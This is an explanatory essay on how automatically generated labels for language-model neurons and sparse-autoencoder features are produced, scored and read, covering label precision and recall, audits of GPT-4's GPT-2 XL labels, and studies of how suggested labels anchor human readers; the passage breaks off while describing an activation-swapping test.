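# How automatically generated labels for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features steer the people who read them

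## How a neuron or feature gets its label, and what the label claims

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in a few words of English what the internal parts of another model respond to, using labels like "religious texts" or "exclamation mark". Researchers have produced millions of these labels because nobody could inspect that many parts by hand, and people now consult them to find out why a model gave a wrong answer or behaved badly. How much a label helps depends on how well it matches the part's behaviour and on what the reader does with it when other evidence appears.

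### Neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and it outputs a single number, its activation, for each token. The neuron "fires" when its activation exceeds some threshold, often zero.

Many neurons are hard to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to two or more apparently unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Google PAIR, a research group at Google, summarises as the idea that models often need to represent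 more things than they have neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull those uses apart. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first model's internal state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Write x for the list of numbers inside the model at one token. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained at OpenAI, the SAE computes

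z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the list b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is what that feature contributes to the sum. Since k is small, only a few features can be active on any one token, which in practice tends to produce features with narrower triggers than neurons have. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into a dictionary of more than 4,000 features, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

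Features are easier to label than neurons, but a neuron is part of the network that produces the answer, whereas an SAE feature is a learned approximation of something in that network. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that a mismatch between a feature and its label can therefore have two causes. The label may be wrong, or the feature may activate on only some instances of a valid concept.

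### Writing and scoring the label

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Later pipelines follow the same pattern and differ mostly in which texts they show the labelling model and how they grade the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes one in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

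One labeling pipeline starts by running a corpus of 10 million tokens through the model and its sparse autoencoder (SAE), in passages of 256 tokens, and recording where each feature fires. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features in a layer never fired on the corpus. For each feature that fired often enough, the pipeline selects 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, puts double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fired, and prompts Llama 3.1 70B to describe what the excerpts have in common. That description becomes the label. The pipeline's developers estimate that this step costs about $200 per million features.

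The label is then graded. A judge model uses it to pick out the excerpts that make the feature fire from a mixture of firing and non-firing excerpts, and its success rate is the detection score. Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing labels using 100 firing and 100 non-firing excerpts per feature, taking ten firing excerpts from each tenth of the range of activation strength.

A common shortcut is to write the label from only the top-activating examples, the excerpts on which the feature fires most strongly. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, a labelling recipe in current use, gives the model these texts, cropped to 24 tokens around the peak, and requires a concise answer. Its recent labels include "cute", "many", "office" and "their". Paulo and colleagues found that labels from top examples are specific but miss many of the weaker firings, while labels from the whole range of strengths can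 become so broad that they are barely informative. A grader who also tested labels only on top examples would never notice the missed firings.

Newer pipelines sample excerpts from a wider range of activation strengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bases each label on up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quarter of the range, and tests the labels on separate articles. Two models from different developers, Qwen and Mistral, each write labels and grade the other's. The test also includes harder negatives, excerpts where a closely similar feature fires but the one under test does not. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) show the labelling model excerpts from several bands of activation strength and some where the feature does not fire, and cap the label at 20 words. The same model,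 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then uses the label to guess which band each of 50 documents came from. The team builds its detector of AI-written text only from features whose labels pass a minimum score.

### What the reader sees

Most people see these labels on a dashboard, a page that shows a feature's label, examples and statistics. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes the site as an open-source platform and public database for interpretability research. In late 2026, Neuronpedia let users search more than 50 million features and other vectors. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced on 9 November 2026 that the site also held 8.6 million neurons and 1.3 million labels from its community.

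Take Neuronpedia's page for feature 5028 of an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on layer 16 of the small model Gemma 2 2B. It has three labels, each from a different language model:

- "high numeric values indicating importance or emphasis in a technical context" (GPT-4o mini)
- "Code snippets/programming syntax" (Gemini 2.0 Flash)
- "game system statuses" (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite)

The labels are hardly paraphrases of one another, and nothing on the page reconciles them. The configuration panel lists the source of the examples as 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each from a public text collection, or about 4.7 million tokens. Two columns list the output tokens that the feature pushes up or down most. The "up" column starts with "enumi", a counter in the typesetting language LaTeX, and "WebVitals", a name from web programming. If anything, these favor the label about code, but the same column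 also contains fragments in Arabic script. The activation density is 0.031%, so the feature fires on roughly one token in 3,200. At that rate it would fire some 1,460 times across the corpus, far more than anyone reads on a dashboard.

Dashboards also include the top-activating examples, a box where readers can test their own text, and a control for steering, which means setting the feature to a chosen value while the model runs. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the 2024 post that launched the site in its present form, warned that maximum activating examples "can be misleading" and called live testing, which the text box allows, crucial for checking one's understanding of a feature.

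Labels can also come with a score of up to 100, according to Neuronpedia's help page *SAE Features*, but many have none. On Neuronpedia's page for feature 28823 of a larger SAE at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, one label is about code that initialises variables and another is about user interactions on web pages. Both are marked "No Scores", so the reader isn't told which is better. The token that the feature promotes most is a semicolon, which fits a good deal of code. Other features have labels that agree on the subject, but one is broader. Neuronpedia lists one Llama 3.1 8B feature both as "religious texts" and as references to Bible chapters and verses. A sermon that cites no verse fits only the broader label, so the two labels imply opposite predictions about whether the feature will fire on it.

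### The literal claim, and two ways for it to fail

We need to know what a label claims before we can say it is wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) interpret a label strictly, as claiming that the neuron fires on all the texts that fit the label and no others. Gao and colleagues apply the same standard when they look for explanations that are both necessary and sufficient for a feature to fire. Even under this interpretation, a label's wording can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues use the label "years between 2000 and 2003" and observe that speakers disagree about whether "between" includes the endpoints.

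We shouldn't expect a four-word phrase to meet that standard exactly, but the standard is useful because it separates two kinds of error that we can count. Let L be the set of texts that fit the label and F the set of texts on which the feature fires.

Label precision = |L ∩ F| / |L|, the share of fitting texts on which the feature fires.

Label recall = |L ∩ F| / |F|, the share of firings that fall on fitting texts.

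Precision drops when the label fits a text but the feature does not activate on it. Recall drops with every off-label activation, meaning an activation on text the label does not fit.

In an example of poor precision from Gao and colleagues, a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a label covering every use of "stop" scores highly under the 2023 method. Dugan and colleagues describe a similar problem with a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the corpus only after "Hello", the labelling model will probably leave out that condition, and the grader, working from the same corpus, will give the label a perfect score.

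Dugan and colleagues think labels across the literature typically fail by being too broad, with high recall and low precision. In an informal check, they had language models turn the labels for some of their features into search patterns. About half the labels were essentially perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite fault, poor recall, in labels generated from the examples with the strongest activations. The results are compatible because Dugan and colleagues show their labelling model excerpts from across the range of activation strengths, which favours broad labels, while showing only the strongest activations favours narrow ones. Knowing which excerpts went into a particular label therefore helps in guessing which way it errs.

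Some papers treat the neuron or feature as a detector of the concept, which swaps the meanings of precision and recall. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), who study an image network in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, say a neuron has high recall when it fires on most of the images that show its concept. By the formulas above, that is high label precision. "Sensitivity" also has different meanings. Tian and colleagues use it for how reliably a feature fires on texts resembling its examples, which is close to label precision, while Paulo and colleagues use it for the share of firings that a label predicts, which is label recall. From here on, the label is always the prediction and the firing is always the outcome.

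### A worked example

In a made-up example, a feature fires on 100 of the 10,000 texts in a corpus. Its label fits 80 texts, including 60 of those on which the feature fires.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Label does not fit | 40 | 9,880 | 9,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Label precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and label recall is 60/100 = 0.60. Suppose the feature fires hardest on texts that fit the label, so that all 20 top-activating examples match it. The label then looks perfect on the dashboard. If the dashboard instead showed a random 20 of the 100 firings, about eight would be off-label, and the reader would see the problem at once.

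A detection score may or may not reveal low recall. A judge that applied the label without mistakes to equal numbers of firing and silent texts would get 60% of the firing texts right and 99.8% of the silent ones, for a score of about 80%. If the firing texts came only from the top 20, the score would be 99.9%. Poor precision is even harder to detect. A vaguer label that fitted 600 texts, including the same 60 firings, would have a precision of 0.10, but the score would fall only from 80% to 77%, because nearly all randomly chosen silent texts have nothing to do with either label. This is a reason to use harder negatives, like those in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

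### When the feature has fired on a failure

Someone diagnosing a failure usually starts with a bad answer from the model and a tool's list of the features that were active, one of which has a suggestive label. The investigator wants to know whether the concept in the label was really there. The best available estimate of the chance that it was, given that the feature fired, is label recall, which is 0.60 in the example. Precision is the chance that the feature fires when the concept is present.

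The chance that the label fits is below 0.60 if the firing was weak. The top 20 examples all fit, but only 40 of the other 80 firings do, so for a firing outside the top 20 the label is as likely to be wrong as right.

How often a neuron responds to images without the labeled concept is easy to confuse with how often its detections are wrong. Dalal and colleagues report that about 12.4% of images without a buffet push their "buffet" neuron above a fifth of its maximum, and they conclude that at most about 12.4% of detections at that level are wrong. That doesn't follow, because the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose one image in a hundred shows a buffet and the neuron responds to every one of them. Among 10,000 images there would be 100 correct detections and about 1,225 false ones, so around 92% of the detections would be wrong.

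Precision matters when someone takes a feature's failure to fire as evidence that the concept is absent. Tian and colleagues tested this without using labels. They had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's own examples, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, only 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to trigger a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples that they rated blind. These features responded to only some instances of their concept, so rewording a label to name the same concept would not have fixed the problem.

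Recall can also mislead in diagnosis because it is estimated from ordinary text, while people investigate failures because something unusual happened. Suppose the 40 off-label firings in the example all came from pages with some odd formatting, and the failing prompts share that formatting. The chance that the concept was present could then be close to zero, even though recall on the corpus is still 0.60. OpenAI gave a similar warning with its 2023 labels, saying that even high-scoring ones "could do very poorly on out-of-distribution texts" because they only describe a correlation.

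### A wrong label and an anchored reader

Everything so far concerns the label and can be measured without a human reader, but anchoring is an effect on the reader. It is the influence of a first piece of information on later judgement, even when later evidence should outweigh it. Neuronpedia puts its labels at the top left of the page, so visitors probably read them first. Someone who has just read "game system statuses" may look for games in the excerpts and dismiss the others as noise. The same person might sort the same excerpts quite differently after reading "Code snippets/programming syntax".

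Readers are anchored by a label when they keep relying on it despite seeing evidence against it. A reader who has seen only the label from the worked example, and assumes the concept is present whenever the feature fires, is misinformed but not yet anchored. The reader is anchored if they then look at a random 20 firings, find eight that do not fit, and still treat the feature as a sign of the concept. Detecting anchoring requires comparing people who saw the label with people who did not, on the same evidence.

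Accurate labels can also anchor readers. Suppose a label has a recall of 0.95 and a failing prompt belongs to the other 5%. The concept is plainly absent from the prompt on the screen, but the reader finds it there anyway. Better sampling and stricter grading would not prevent this mistake and may make it more likely, since people get little practice in doubting a label that is nearly always right.

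## Experiments on people who read with a label or explanation in view

Psychologists measured how a first number or a name influences people's judgments long before anyone labelled a neuron. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

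In 1932, Leonard Carmichael, H. P. Hogan and A. A. Walter showed people twelve ambiguous line drawings and named an object just before each one. They called two circles joined by a line "eyeglasses" for one group and a "dumbbell" for another. When people redrew the figures from memory, their drawings tended to look more like the object they had heard named.

A feature's label is more like the words in the 1932 experiment than the wheel, since it is usually informative and comes with the material it describes. But the people in that experiment redrew the figures from memory, whereas a dashboard reader can look back at the excerpts. The experiment more closely resembles an investigator skimming forty labels and later writing up from memory which concepts were active.

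Looking back helps only if the reader looks for the right thing. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes an experiment in which Peter Wason gave people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it. They could propose other sequences, such as 3, 5, 7, and learn whether each obeyed it. The rule was simply that the numbers ascend, but people found it hard to discover, presumably because they kept proposing sequences that fitted their own guess.

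The same habit would lead people testing a label to miss activations on texts it doesn't describe. Suppose a feature labelled "sermons" fires on all archaic English. A reader who types sermons into the dashboard's text box will see the feature fire every time and be reassured. Only a text that doesn't fit the label, such as an old property deed, would expose the off-label activation. Testing with fitting texts can therefore reveal poor label precision but not poor label recall.

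### Patterns that change with the corpus

People can also misread a neuron with no label in view. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events, and many started with a date. In a collection of novels, they had characters pulling a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each list looked coherent, and a reader who had seen only one would probably have labeled the neuron with confidence.

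The team then checked whether this was specific to one neuron. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or drawn at random. The top-activating sets came from 25 neurons and 33 random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons), and another 29 sets were random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
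|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

Across the four text collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions showed patterns as well as the neurons did, which weakens the case for treating a coherent list of top examples as evidence that a neuron stands for something. Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the extreme end of almost any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a topic. Each text collection also occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so changing the collection changes the topic. The team did find some directions that tracked the same words in all four collections.

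The annotators contributed to the illusion too. At least one of the two saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences, and another reported 23 patterns in 40 sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that some patterns may come from an annotator's "(overactive) imagination".

This experiment shows how a reader could check a wrong label in good faith and still miss the error, though it does not measure anchoring by labels, because nobody saw one. If the label and the dashboard's examples come from the same corpus, they will agree when the reader compares them, and the reader will need text from elsewhere to discover the problem. The illusion may be weaker for SAE features, which have narrower triggers, but the remedy is still to try a second corpus.

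### When a language model suggests the answer

The experiments closest to a labelled dashboard come from text annotation, where people read a passage and choose the tags that describe it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main material was 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible tags. Five people tagged each quote. Some worked unaided, and others saw tags suggested by GPT-4, either as text below the quote, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted in the form.

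The team measured the share of GPT-4's tags that the human crowd also chose, using stricter and looser definitions of the crowd's choice:

| Annotators who had to choose the tag | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions, so telling people that the tags came from AI did not prevent the effect. Pre-highlighted answers produced the most unanimity, at 38%. People who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better or worse on built-in comprehension questions.

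The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. Unaided crowds applied the tag "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while crowds who saw GPT-4's text suggestions applied it to 19. GPT-4's tags had an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.47 when measured against the unaided crowd, and 0.79 when measured against people who had seen its suggestions. A team that validated its feature labels by asking people who had already read them would risk inflating its results in the same way.

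Some of this shift may be reasonable. The tags were subjective and unaided annotators often disagreed, so a suggestion could settle a close call without making anyone's answer worse. Schroeder and colleagues showed that people tagged the same quotes differently depending on whether they saw a machine's answer, but a strict test of anchoring would also need suggestions that the researchers knew to be wrong, and they did not include any.

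Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, studied experts rather than crowdworkers, who might be unusually willing to go along with a suggestion. Four experts in international policy analysed interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, two listed topics unaided and two started from a list written by GPT-4. The unaided pair ended up with 27 topics and the assisted pair with 12. The assisted pair spent most of their effort grouping or deleting GPT-4's topics and little adding their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had missed entirely. One of the five was "Policing and Surveillance", which the experts defended firmly although it took up only a small part of the interviews.

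Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to the worry that a label makes readers overlook other activity. The assisted experts had the full interviews but still added little that was not on the machine's list. However, each group had only two people, so the difference could be partly due to who was in which pair.

In the second stage, each expert assigned topics to the paragraphs of one interview unaided and of another with GPT-4's assignments in view. Average agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, was 43.9% unaided and 71.5% with its suggestions, which also made the experts more than twice as fast. Agreement rose for all four experts, from 29.0% to 84.4% for one but only from 59.6% to 62.2% for another. Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, but they calculated it over hundreds of paragraphs that came from only four people. The result suggests that expertise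 does not make a reader immune to suggested labels, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for experts in general.

### Explanations, confidence and first impressions

A second group of experiments tested how people use explanations of a model's decisions. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether visual explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. Its 950 participants, 50 in each of 19 studies, judged image classifiers using either heatmaps of the important regions or matching patches from other images. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Depending on the method and the images, they accepted 66% to 76% of the correct predictions and 54% to 67% of the wrong ones.

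Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. The explanations were poor at exposing errors, but the study doesn't show that they caused the misplaced belief, because no group judged the predictions without them. The team had hidden the names of the predicted classes, so such a group would have had no basis for judging, and the team compared the results with a coin toss instead. People who tend to say yes regardless of the explanation would produce much the same numbers.

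In a second task, participants saw four predictions with their explanations side by side and chose the one they thought was right. With GradCAM, a heatmap method, on images of birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model had identified the species and 26.4% when it had not, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues expected the side-by-side format to reduce confirmation bias because people have to weigh several explanations at once. By the same reasoning, a dashboard with three conflicting labels may cause less confirmation bias than one with a single label, although the study did not test this.

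HIVE also included a small test in which participants in some studies on everyday images saw the true name of what was in the picture. Participants' accuracy on images the model had classified correctly fell from 51.2% to 49.2% with GradCAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with another heatmap method, BagNet. Scores varied so much between participants that gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

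Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, did include a group without explanations. They asked 110 students to check whether a kitchen's staff were following its rules, using a tool that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. Half the students started with rules involving things the tool recognised well, and half started with rules involving things it often missed. Within each half, some saw explanations of the tool's answers and some did not.

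Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they trusted the tool too much. Students who saw its weaknesses first underestimated what it did well. Both groups anchored on their early experience of the system, but the effect was modest, with the order accounting for about 6% of the variation in mistakes.

The explanations made no detectable difference to the number of mistakes. Students who had seen explanations later predicted the tool's output on new images correctly 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for students who had not. But the students with explanations were more confident in their predictions and had run fewer searches per rule. They were not necessarily careless, since mistakes did not increase. The combination is still a bad sign for someone using feature labels to diagnose a failure, because it means feeling surer and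 checking less without understanding the system any better.

Whether an explanation anchors people may depend on its kind. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a study by Chen and colleagues, who had participants think aloud as they used explanations. They found anchoring when people used graphs of the input's properties but not when they used examples. The examples that dashboards show next to a label may help less, because a model often wrote the label from those same examples, which makes them the least likely to contradict it.

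### Why rating studies cannot detect anchoring

Most studies that showed people a neuron's label were designed to grade the label. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced an automatic method for labelling neurons in image networks, is typical. Its crowd study covered up to 200 neurons in each of five layers of two networks. Three raters per neuron saw the label with the ten images that activated the neuron most. They rated how much they agreed that the label fitted on a five-point scale, and on average they agreed.

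*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls showing raters a label alongside top-activating inputs "perhaps the most common" way to evaluate labels, and points out that this method measures only recall. It measures recall only among the strongest activations, so the label in the earlier worked example would get a perfect score.

The other problem lies with the rater. Suppose that a share s of the images really fit the label, and that reading the label leads raters to accept a share a of the images that don't. If they also accept every image that fits, then

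agreement = s + (1 − s)a

Agreement of 80% could mean that 80% of the images fit the label and the label misled nobody (s = 0.8, a = 0). It could equally mean that half the images fit and the label led raters to accept 60% of the rest (s = 0.5, a = 0.6). The study measures only total agreement, so its results can't show how much of that agreement comes from the label being accurate and how much from raters being anchored by it.

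Recruiting more raters averages out independent errors but doesn't remove a shared bias, and raters who have all read the same label may all lean the same way. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, unanimity rose from 8% to as much as 38% when everyone saw the same suggestions, so agreement between raters may partly result from the label.

Better sampling helps more. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes estimating how well a label describes a neuron's behaviour across all inputs, and uses importance sampling to choose the inputs most worth showing to raters. This cuts the cost about 30-fold compared with choosing inputs uniformly. If raters don't know which inputs made the neuron fire, a rater who sees the concept everywhere will also see it in inputs where the neuron didn't fire, which lowers the label's score instead of only raising it. A low score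 could still come from either a bad label or a suggestible rater.

An experimenter can roughly estimate *a*, the agreement that comes merely from showing a label, by giving some raters a label borrowed from another neuron and measuring how often they accept it for images it clearly doesn't fit. The borrowed label has to be plausible, or raters will reject it too easily and the estimate will be too low.

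### Asking readers to write the description first

Another approach is to withhold the label and test how people interpret the evidence alone. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, did this with two SAE features from an image model, one that responded to tree branches and one to water. Participants saw five top-activating images, each divided into 16 squares marked with low, medium or high activation, and described in their own words what the feature responded to. They then predicted the activation of every square in ten new images, five top-activating and five random.

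The team kept the 16 of 21 participants who had given a usable description of at least one feature. The correlation between their predictions and the real activations averaged 0.51 for the branch feature and 0.63 for the water feature. Google's Gemma model, which wrote its own descriptions and worked from captions of the squares, scored 0.66 and 0.88. Most participants named the right concept, but some suggested others. One thought the branch feature might relate to the bird's habitat or size.

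Six of the 20 test images did not activate the feature at all. The seven participants who had written more detailed descriptions recognised all or nearly all of these. A vague description, whether written by a person or a model, makes it hard to tell when a feature should not activate.

This design records what a person believes before any machine-written label can influence it, then tests that belief on new cases. People can still anchor on their own first guess, as Wason's participants apparently did, but their guesses differ, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes than people who have all read the same label. Chiaburu and colleagues had no comparison group that saw Gemma's descriptions, so the study can't show whether reading them would have improved people's predictions or narrowed their attention. Two features with such recognisable concepts would also be an easy test.

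### The missing comparison

A direct test of how labels steer readers would randomly show or hide the label on a feature dashboard and keep everything else the same. None of the studies described here did that, though others may have. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes close in its setting. Its participants spent 30 minutes using an SAE tool to investigate the predictions and errors of a news article classifier. The session was deliberately open-ended, so the study does not compare readers who had a label with readers who did not.

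The comparison would not be hard to set up. All participants would see the same random 20 firings of the feature from the worked example, about eight of which do not fit the label. One group would also see the label, a second would see no label, and a third would see a plausible label from another feature. Participants would then say what the feature responds to and predict whether it will fire on some new texts. If the first group noticed the off-label firings less often than the second, the label would have drawn attention away from them. The third group would show anchoring in the strict sense if it stuck with the other feature's label despite 20 examples to the contrary.

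Until someone runs it, the annotation experiments are the best guide, because they also put a short machine-written phrase next to a text that the reader can check. They make it likely that labels sway dashboard readers in the same direction, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is. Crowdworkers choosing among subjective tags had no way to find out that a suggestion was wrong, whereas a dashboard reader can type in a new text and see whether the feature fires. Researchers who know how unreliable labels can be may also resist them better than crowdworkers.

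Other differences could make the effect stronger. An annotator has to read every quote, but an investigator with a long list of active features may never open the examples behind most of the labels. A wrong label would misinform that investigator rather than anchor their reading of the examples, and hiding the label would force them to read the examples.

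## GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, and the tests that followed

An investigator who never opens the examples relies entirely on the label, so it matters how often labels are wrong. Some of the best evidence concerns the labels OpenAI released in May 2023 for GPT-2 XL's neurons. Each label came with a score, and outside researchers soon tested how reliable the scores were.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 in two roles. In the first, it wrote the labels. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that the team ran 50,000 excerpts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the ones that activated each neuron most. In its second role, as the simulator, GPT-4 saw only the label and some test excerpts, and guessed the neuron's activation on every token. The simulation score is the correlation between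 the guesses and the real activations:

r = Σ(a − ā)(g − ḡ) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(g − ḡ)² )

Here a is the real activation on a token, g is the guess, ā and ḡ are their averages, and the sums run over all the tokens in the test excerpts. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random excerpts might contain no firing, and the team also scored labels on five top-activating excerpts mixed with five random ones.

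More than 1,000 neurons got a label that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Labels written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, and scores dropped steeply for models larger than GPT-2 XL. According to the paper's list of contributions, Leo Gao first noticed that the labels were "overly broad".

### An audit of 300 high-scoring labels

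Huang and colleagues tested a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8, which cover the top 0.6% of all neurons. They built two sets of test sentences.

To measure label precision, the team asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and to write a sentence containing each. A sentence counted as an error if it did not activate the neuron. To measure label recall, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fitted the label. Words that didn't fit counted as off-label activations. Over 95% of the sentences passed a manual check, and the team discarded the rest, as well as any ambiguous ones. Most of GPT-3.5's mistakes involved labels about spelling, which the team could check with search patterns instead.

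Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. F1, their harmonic mean, averaged 0.56. When the team paired labels with randomly chosen neurons, F1 fell to zero, so the labels did carry information about their own neurons. But even for labels that GPT-4 had graded as excellent, half of the firings in the test were on text that the label didn't describe.

The exact figures depend on choices in the test. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This lowers measured recall, because weak, noisy activations that the label doesn't predict count as misses. It also raises measured precision, because even the faintest response to a text that fits the label counts as a success. Recall probably also depends on how many sentences of each kind were in the test, so 0.50 is not an estimate of recall on ordinary text.

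One label in the audit was "days of the week". Its neuron behaved like this:

| Sentence | Contains a day of the week | Neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| "I have a music class every Wednesday evening" | Yes | Yes |
| "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery…" | Yes | No |
| "Philadelphia is where the Declaration of Independence…" | No | Yes |

The team also found that the neuron fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and that the days it missed had no "on" before them. GPT-4 had apparently been given many sentences with phrases like "on Monday" and named the day rather than the construction. The label "words after 'on'" would not be quite right either, as the first sentence in the table shows.

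GPT-4 labelled one neuron "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact of the pandemic, and the neuron responded about equally to both. Someone who trusted the label and saw the neuron fire on a prompt the model had failed on might conclude that the model had treated a disaster as trivial. In a sample of 100 labels with recall errors, at least six involved opposites like these. Most of the others involved words that were unrelated to the label but related to each other.

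### How a half-wrong label can score perfectly

Across the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score, so a reader choosing among them would have gained nothing by picking the highest-scoring one. But all of these labels had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weaker within such a narrow band than across the full range. A label scoring 0.9 may still be better than one scoring 0.1.

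Huang and colleagues used a made-up case to explain how the score could miss so much. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". On a test set with equal numbers of each year, the label's precision is 0.5. Now score it on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", and the simulator correctly predicts activation there. The mistake comes to light only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If a share p of the corpus does, the chance of that is

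1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that the random excerpts used for scoring include such a mention is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the label can get a perfect score. This somewhat overstates how often the error would go undetected, because nearby years often appear together and "2001" may turn up in a top excerpt next to "2000". The estimate is more accurate for concepts that rarely appear together.

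*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* traces the problem to the choice of excerpts. It describes a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has a recall of 1, the same as "pet", but a precision of only 0.5. A sound score should drop when someone widens a correct label to include extra cases, or narrows it to leave out half of the cases. Of the 18 scoring methods compared, five passed both tests. Correlation was one of the five, but it failed when calculated on a mixture of top and random excerpts, which is how OpenAI had calculated it.

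Detection scores have the same blind spot when the silent texts are chosen at random, as in the earlier worked example. EleutherAI, the research group behind a widely used labelling pipeline, acknowledged this when it introduced the scores in 2024. Detection's advantage was its lower cost. The group put the price of labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

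### Swapping activations to test for cause

Even a label that perfectly predicted when a neuron fires would not show whether the neuron affects the model's answer. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might prepare the model to write a capital letter or help it count sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a neuron influences the model's output by swapping its activations between prompts. Suppose the model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001, and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter runs the second prompt but sets the neuron to the value it had during the first. If the model relies on that neuron to represent the year, it should now answer 2001.

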